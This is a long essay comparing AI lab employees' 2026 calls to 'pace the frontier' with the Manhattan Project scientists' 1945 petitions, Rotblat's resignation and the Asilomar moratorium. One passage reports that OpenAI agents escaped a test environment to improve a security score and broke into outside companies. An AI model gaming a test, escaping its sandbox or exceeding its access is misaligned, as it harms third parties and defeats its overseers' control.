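# The atomic scientists' petitions and the Asilomar moratorium as models for AI lab workers

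## What are AI workers being asked to do, and why do people cite 1945 and 1975?

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier AI companies. People disagree about whether their employees should practice collective restraint, which means acting together to slow, stop or set conditions on their own work. Supporters think AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that the people building it are unusually well placed to respond. Opponents think joint restraint would be futile, because rivals would carry on, or harmful, because the most cautious people would be the ones to step back.

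Both sides argue from history and often cite three episodes. In June and July 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, wrote the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, which urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning or conditions. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities that August. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control privately at the Pugwash conferences, seeking influence through these talks and through talks with their governments. In 1974, leading geneticists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules.

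People usually cite 1945 as evidence that scientists lose control of what they build once a government owns it, and 1975 as evidence that scientists can stop themselves.

"Restraint" covers at least four kinds of action, and each depends on different people. A petition to a government works only if officials want to listen. In bargaining, workers make demands of an employer, usually through a union, and back them with some threat of disruption. Workers can refuse or leave the work without anyone's permission, but this has an effect only if they are hard to replace. A moratorium is an agreement among researchers not to do certain work, and it holds only while nearly everyone capable of the work complies. The Chicago scientists petitioned, and the geneticists agreed on a moratorium. AI workers in 2026 have mostly petitioned, with one notable step toward bargaining.

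### The letter of July 2026

The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The signers argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would design and train their successors. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build those technical and political tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

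The signers are asking for the option to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now, and readers have often missed the difference. An opinion piece in Deseret News said they were asking to slow development until humans can control the models. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Some signers do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the site that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, however, does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google worries that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt at it would have a plan behind it. A signature therefore shows that someone supports having the option,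 but it is weak evidence of whether they would use it.

The signers include some of the AI labs' most senior people. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the day of publication that they included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore unusual as a worker protest, because the signers at Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with their employers.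 Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a count by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a plain-text copy of the list.

The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a security test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on 28 July to 1,224 the next day. The developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August, and Deseret News reported 1,376 in the first full week of August.

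How large a share of the workforce is that? Andrew Trask made an estimate on the evening of 28 July, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduced:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
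| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The LinkedIn headcounts are accurate enough to rank the companies by the share of employees who signed. Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's, and no plausible error in LinkedIn's data would reverse that order. The shares don't show what fraction of researchers signed, because the headcounts include sales, recruiting and legal staff, and the signers include account executives and an associate general counsel. Mowshowitz treats 10,219 as the headcount of DeepMind alone, but the people who signed under "Google" include at least one from Google Cloud, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name recurs in a job title. The figures also date from the first day, when many employees may not have seen the letter.

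Mowshowitz observes that a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Their prominence is what counts for a petition, but for a strike it would matter which of them run training. A few do, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic.

Some of the people who fear AI most found the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it still downplayed the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge the way they disagree about AI, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising better commutes. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also objected to "emerging risks" because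 readers could take it to mean today's security breaches when the signers meant the end of humanity. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research runs out of control.

Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. He too was sad about the opening sentence, and he prefers Soares's version of the key clause. But he thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He also defends the letter's reference to "work already underway" on monitoring model releases. Soares read it as pretending that things were under control, while Mowshowitz reads it as a pitch to the White House that ties the request to existing policy. The government had already been intervening. Nolan describes two months in which it restricted and selectively released frontier models, with few rules.

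Soares and Mowshowitz disagree about what a petition is for. Soares judges the letter as a warning to the public, and by that standard it is mealy-mouthed. Mowshowitz judges it as a way to get rivals to agree publicly on one next step, which it did.

### Which history the signers reach for

By the end of 28 July, 70 signers had left an optional personal comment. Several refer to nuclear history. Alex Zhao of OpenAI recalls the fear that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and notes that the Manhattan Project went ahead anyway; he expects competition with China to push people into similar gambles. Gao compares an AI that builds better AIs to a runaway chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic likens AI to splitting the atom. Fin Moorhouse of DeepMind, in a later comment that Deseret News quoted, points to the first nuclear reactor in 1942, whose builders fitted control rods to regulate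 the reaction: "We need control rods for the intelligence explosion." Ullas Gargi of Meta instead cites the treaty that dealt with the ozone hole.

None of the 70 comments names Leo Szilard, James Franck, Pugwash or Asilomar. The signers' historical examples are mostly hazards and the devices that contain them, though in the ozone case governments agreed to limit an industry. The signers don't mention scientists who petitioned, quit or stopped work. That fits the letter's request, since someone who wants equipment such as control rods has no particular reason to think about disputes between the people who build a technology and the people who own it.

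The comparison with 1945 came from a reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post, who wrote that the letter recalled physicists signing a letter against nuclear weapons. Those physicists "just didn't end up being a very important voice" in politics, the reader wrote, despite having built the weapons. The reader thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI staff pressed their board to bring back Altman. In this reader's view, a letter aimed at US policy lacks that leverage, especially if it proposes sharing decisions about a key military technology with other countries. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed, writing that officials know they don't know what is important, so credible public signals give them cover to act.

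These are comments under a blog post, and neither offers evidence beyond an example or two. But the first reader identifies a weakness in the letter. Its signers have real power over their employers but addressed their request to somebody else.

### How much leverage, and for how long

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), argues that AI workers' power is about to shrink. AI researchers can command enormous pay because, for now, nobody can train better models without them. But they are working toward a system that does AI research by itself. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their most expensive staff with computer chips, and a threat to stop work will lose its force. Mowshowitz likewise urges employees to organize now because they will probably lose leverage over time.

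There is evidence that the process has begun. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Alex Cloud, a signer who works there, said that a year earlier he wrote his own code, and now he gives Claude high-level instructions. But workers' leverage may not be falling yet. An engineer who directs AI agents gets more done than before, so for a while her absence may hurt the company more. Leverage would fall when the agents no longer need directing, and Lovely himself expects full automation to take longer than the most excited forecasters suggest.

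In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees in the UK voted to unionize, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Citing the Guardian, he lists their demands: a commitment to build nothing whose main purpose is to hurt people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they are considering protests and "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. They voted to unionize because they objected to military work, specifically a Pentagon deal and Google's work for Israel, and they did not demand that AI be slowed down.

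A more drastic scheme is still only a proposal. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt their work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each signer would promise to stop work that advances AI capabilities for at least K months, on condition that at least N employees of *each* frontier lab make the same promise. N and K would be set after a survey of lab employees. Signers could take unpaid leave or keep coming to work and do only safety research. Their names would stay secret until the condition was met, while a website showed running totals for each lab with the labs' names hidden.

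The condition is clever because nobody has to stop alone, but it also looks like the scheme's weakest point. The author lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and any one of them can block the trigger if too few of its staff sign. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter, even though signing it required far less of people than a walkout would. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the author expects their researchers to face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job.

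The practical obstacles are also serious. Organizers would have to verify where each person works without alerting the employer, and the author admits to having no risk-free way to do this. Strikers could lose their jobs. Many researchers at American companies are foreign, and those on H-1B visas who were fired would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

Workers have reason to fear dismissal, since Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after they protested a contract with the Israeli government. People also worry about who would replace them, including some who think AI will probably kill everyone. They argue that a researcher who quits will be replaced by someone nearly as skilled who cares less about the danger, so it is better to stay and be there when a pause becomes possible. This is a serious argument against resigning alone, but a weaker one against a joint walkout, because a company cannot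 quickly replace several hundred specialists whom its rivals also want.

The harder problem is that rivals can take over work that one company's employees refuse to do. After employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, Google let the contract lapse in 2019, and Palantir took it over. One reader of the pledge proposal used an index of model capabilities to estimate that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI's employees to join as well. He also raised the possibility that progress depends mainly on computing power and data, in which case researchers have less leverage than people suppose. The proposal's author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers might not have this leverage for much longer.

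Lovely answers that workers at the rival firms have leverage too, and that examples spread. He thinks AI workers can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to dissuade their employers from automating AI research, because that is what the companies want most.

### What Washington has done since

The letter was addressed to the US government, and a few politicians answered it directly. Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed it on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), though he wanted mandatory rules, which is more than the signers had requested. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, took up the phrase "pace the frontier" in a call for coordinated efforts.

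In September the executives went further than their employees' letter had. Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers supported him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He was responding to the executives, so his remarks are at most an indirect answer to the July letter. He had dinner with Amodei later that month but did not change his position, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, 2026). In mid-September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on the subject (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

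On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord came two months after the letter, but that timing is not evidence that the letter caused it, because the escaped agents and the executives' own appeal came in between. A company could satisfy such controls and audits while training new models as fast as it liked.

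## What did the Manhattan Project scientists ask for in 1945, and does their failure apply to AI?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, spent the spring of 1945 trying to see the president. He had written a memo arguing that the atomic bomb would matter more after the war than during it, partly because an enemy could smuggle one into an American city. Albert Einstein wrote to Franklin Roosevelt urging him to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk, as Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002). Szilard then tried to see Harry Truman but instead met James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state.

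The meeting went badly. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard expected it to lead to a postwar arms race with the Soviet Union.

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. On 1 June, at Byrnes's suggestion, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers reports that historians believe Truman met Byrnes later that day and made the decision. If they are right, every later appeal reached Truman's government after he had already decided.

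### The Franck Report

The Franck Report is dated 11 June. Its seven signatories, including Szilard, worked at the Met Lab and were chaired by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. They wrote as if the question were still open. Byers thinks Arthur Compton, the lab's director, had told senior staff about the Interim Committee but not what it would advise.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the United States could not keep its lead in atomic weapons for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and Russia probably had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make Americans safe either, because a rival with fewer weapons might be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. The report concluded that only international control could offer real protection. Other countries had strong reasons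 to want it, so the obstacle was mistrust. A surprise American attack would create a lot of mistrust, because other countries would hardly believe that the United States wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and used without warning.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

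The Franck Report, known for urging restraint, also made a less familiar case for quietly building more bombs. This argument was for readers who thought international control was hopeless. In that case, the report argued, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because rivals would then start later and with less certainty that a bomb was possible. If the government kept funding the work in the meantime, the American lead would grow.

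The scientists were fairly accurate about the timing. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Whether a demonstration would have prevented the race is much harder to judge. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviets from inside the project since about 1943, according to Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*. Stalin therefore knew before Hiroshima that the Americans were building a bomb in secret.

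Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that it left out the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. The first complaint was wrong, because Franck and his colleagues had mentioned the saving of American lives and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh it.

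Compton then helped judge the report he had criticized. He was one of four scientists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, with Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June the panel replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." But it recommended that Washington tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Truman only mentioned vaguely to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

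People still dispute whether the panel was right about the demonstration. Stimson later argued that only a tremendous shock would make Japan surrender. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb or an invasion. Szilard said in 1960 that the demonstration had not been the real issue, since threatening violence to force a surrender was as immoral as using it. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

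The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. Franck's group had been nearly as modest, saying they did not presume to speak with authority on policy, but they felt obliged to speak up because they knew about a danger hidden from everyone else. People still disagree in the same way about whether an AI engineer's opinion on regulation deserves extra weight. Franck's reason is weaker for AI workers because the public has heard the warnings about AI, although employees still know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't.

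### The poll and the petition

In July Compton had the Met Lab's scientists polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, recorded 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled:

| What should the United States do? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
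| Stage a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Stage an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Nagamiya's date of 12 July, a Thursday, is probably right.

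Nagamiya counts about 40% as opposed or hesitant, which fits the total for the last three rows. It would be equally accurate to say that 72% wanted a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender, or that only 13% would have ruled out military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan" (46%), is also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base, and an official who wanted to bomb a city could have taken the 46% as support. The poll does show that the lab was not united behind Szilard.

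By then Szilard had started his petition. In the 3 July draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. He conceded that the United States might have to re-examine its position if Japan rejected publicly announced terms. He sent the draft to colleagues at two other Manhattan Project sites, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but thought it important that scientists go on record. He wrote that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

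He wrote that on 4 July. The same day, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence to use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945).

The draft got 59 signatures, and Szilard softened it to get more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, dropped the line about annihilating cities. Szilard now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, he wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. This version got only 11 more signatures than the draft. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about the same tradeoff, between stronger wording and more signatures, over *Pacing the Frontier* 81 years later.

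Accounts of the final petition disagree about the number of signers. Seventy people signed it in Chicago, including Szilard, and all their names survive. Counts of 69 leave Szilard out. Compton recalled Szilard telling him 67, and the published edition of Szilard's reminiscences gives 68. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, went through the sheets in the National Archives and found another 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, including his own. More people might have signed there, but the Army stopped the petition from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

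Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly handed the signed petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's package reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file, and Truman never saw it. Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to the president, arguing that this would make the scientists easier to control. After the war Groves had the petition reclassified as secret, although Szilard said it contained no secrets, and it stayed that way until 1958.

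The signers ran more risk than Szilard had told them. Two archival lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, classify them as "Important" or "Not Important" and in many cases give the date they left the project. The archivist Gene Dannen concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that few signers kept working in the weapons industry, though some who stopped had moral objections to the work.

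Groves obstructed the petition, but it probably would not have mattered if Truman had read it, because the government had already made its decision by July. Truman did hear from one critic, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, who dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to attack without warning. Bard told him at the White House that the Navy had already blockaded Japan and an invasion would not be necessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and the plans went ahead. Truman might also have replied to the petition that he had partly done what Szilard asked. On 26 July the Allies publicly called on Japan to surrender, though they did not say whether it could keep its emperor, which turned out to be the condition Japan cared about.

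### Physicists who kept quiet

Szilard had more success urging restraint in 1940, when the people he needed to persuade were other physicists. They feared that Germany would use their research to make a bomb, so they held back several papers. Szilard was perhaps the first to do so, in February. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict AI development, retells the story and quotes Fermi's remark that physicists, not generals, started atomic secrecy.

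Probably the most important of those papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, but that doesn't absorb too many of them. The measurement indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well, and the American reactor program used it. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of for their key experiments.

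The silence probably kept the Germans from correcting their mistake, but how much that mattered is unclear. Arvin Quist, the historian whom Mark and Scher cite, claims only that German efforts "might have been significantly different" had they known the American result. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb, and it decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb program on the American scale.

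The physicists' decision to stop publishing is a closer precedent for AI researchers than the petition, because they were restricting their own work and needed nobody's permission. But it is a limited precedent, because they carried on with the research, which Szilard had already helped persuade Roosevelt to support. Similarly, an AI company that keeps its training methods secret may slow its rivals but not itself. The physicists were also lucky that the Germans got their own measurement wrong, and an AI lab can't count on its competitors to make a similar mistake.

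Mark and Scher suggest that the government could classify dangerous AI research as it classifies nuclear research, though they expect First Amendment problems. The 1940s give a reason to be wary of this idea, because the Army took over the secrecy that physicists had invented and used it to stop them from circulating a petition.

### The lessons people draw

*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares the AI researchers now raising alarms with Manhattan Project scientists who saw the dangers but "felt impotent" to impose limits. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral and political responsibility. Both can be right, because physicists had a lot of influence in 1939, when the government needed them to explain what was possible, and very little by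 July 1945.

Some people who worry about AI races blame the scientists for how they used their influence while they had it. The physicists urged the United States into a race with Hitler, but Germany was not really racing. On this view, they mainly brought the bomb forward, perhaps by a decade. If it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have been more likely. By the same reasoning, AI researchers should check that a rival is really racing before they help their country go faster, distrust demands for secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily.

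The obvious reply is that joining was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission only months before, and nobody outside Germany knew what its government would do with the discovery. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who wrote in Britain in 1940 that it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but they saw no defense except the threat to retaliate with the same weapon. People who make the mistaken-race argument often accept that joining was reasonable. A sensible decision can still rest on a false belief, so they stress the importance of finding out what rivals are doing.

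Staying on the project is harder to defend, because by late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, formally resigned. An AI researcher writing in Scientific American points to the scientists who kept working after the German effort had stopped, and is determined that AI scientists should not do the same.

The mistaken-race argument needs adjusting for AI. The companies are certainly racing one another, since they release models every few months and anyone can compare them. A government is more likely than the companies to repeat the 1939 mistake, by starting a crash program because it fears a secret Chinese one. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and that a few months later the energy secretary called the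 AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### How well does 1945 fit?

The appeals of 1945 concerned the use of a weapon that was almost finished. The Army tested the first bomb on 16 July, the day before the date on Szilard's final petition, and the petition's signers were not asking to stop building bombs. They could not have delayed the first bomb much, since their Chicago laboratory, the Met Lab, had largely solved its main problems. *Pacing the Frontier* is about developing AI, and its signers' employers still need them. The Chicago scientists never tried to slow their own work, so their failure is poor evidence that AI workers can't slow theirs.

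The better match is *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter that Google and OpenAI employees wrote in February 2026 about military use of AI. Like Szilard's co-signers, they tried to limit how a government used technology that already existed. The Google DeepMind staff who voted to unionize that May had similar objections. If the 1945 failure applies to AI, it applies most to these workers, since a government that has the technology and wants to use it may go ahead despite their objections.

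Even so, AI blurs the line between use and development because an AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, can help build its successor. A rule about how companies may use their models internally could therefore also slow development. Another difference, according to Gibbons, is that companies release AI models to the public, unlike nuclear weapons, and the harm comes later from people who misuse them.

Secrecy did a lot to defeat the scientists, and most of that secrecy is absent today. Groves kept project workers so ignorant of one another's tasks that many did not know they were making a bomb, which left few people who could sign a petition. Those who did know could not legally tell the public. *Pacing the Frontier* was public from the start, so officials can ignore the letter but can't keep it secret. AI employees still keep their companies' secrets, however, so outsiders have to take some of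 their warnings on trust.

In 1945, two of the scientists' own leaders worked against them. Compton undercut the Franck Report, and Oppenheimer kept the petition out of Los Alamos. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Such support makes a letter easier to deliver and safer to sign, but an official can learn less from the signatures, because an employee who publicly agrees with the boss risks little. Szilard's co-signers had nothing to gain from signing, which is a reason to take them seriously.

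The US government owned the bomb, whereas competing companies develop AI. Truman could decide not to drop the bomb, so in principle Szilard needed to convince only him. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the power of chief executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release a model that could eventually harm millions. The comparison works for a single release but not for slowing the whole field, because a chief executive who holds back leaves rivals free to carry on. The same competition helps individual workers, who can quit and be hired by a rival. A Met Lab physicist who wanted to keep working on chain reactions had nowhere else in the country to go.

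That is why *Pacing the Frontier* appeals to the government, as Szilard did, and the comparison with 1945 is strongest here. Franck and his colleagues also wanted countries to hold back together. Their report has a section on rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it, because "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without real controls. The report went to an administration whose next secretary of state saw the bomb as an advantage over Russia. President Trump has a similar concern about China.

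## What did the atomic scientists achieve by resigning or by organising after the war?

Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, left almost six months before the Franck Report. The Polish physicist had started work on an atomic bomb in England in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. He had qualms even then and asked his old professor in Poland for advice. The professor said he would not do such work himself. In January 1944 Rotblat joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

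Over that year Rotblat lost his reason for being there. In March General Groves remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls feeling that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him about a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat asked to leave after James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him in October that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. He recounted this conversation in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989.

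The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier claiming that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months and invented conversations, but he could easily refute the dates they gave. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

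His departure made no visible difference to the project. One physicist could hardly delay an effort of that size by leaving, and because he had to keep quiet, he couldn't persuade anyone to follow him.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he gathered from conversations why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the project. The AI researcher writing in Scientific American calls Rotblat's words "an eerily accurate description" of the ethos of AI research today.

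### A resignation in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026), which Rotblat could not have done.

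Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI.

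His posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that several more senior people had said much the same before. He thinks the posts drew more attention because the public had by then turned against data centers, and he warns that a large audience isn't evidence that a claim is true.

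It is hard to find any effect of Coxon's resignation on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but they began doing so before he left. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. Amodei also urged companies to slow down that month, but the July letter and the escaped agents came first, so nobody can say how much Coxon contributed.

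Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because Germany, the rival he feared, had given up trying to build a bomb. Coxon's former employers still have rivals, and he thinks racing them is the danger. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

### Michael Nielsen on people who build what they fear

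The scientist Michael Nielsen, who has worked on AI, met a senior person at an AI startup who thought humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), Nielsen uses the Manhattan Project to ask what moral choices such people have. One reader of *Linkpost*, a forum post that quotes the essay at length, doubted the person's explanation, since other jobs also pay for nice houses, and suspected the real reason was conformity.

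Nielsen describes the choices several of the physicists made. He thinks Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union, were sincere, brave and terribly wrong. Robert Wilson joined the bomb project to beat the Nazis, half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, and regretted staying. Robert Oppenheimer later explained his own choices, but Nielsen thinks his explanations sound like excuses.

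Nielsen offers Rotblat as an answer to people who say it's fine to help build a technology because one person can't stop it. Rotblat didn't expect to affect the Manhattan Project by leaving. But Nielsen thinks the decision to leave started a train of thought that led Rotblat to found the Pugwash conferences, which helped reduce the nuclear threat.

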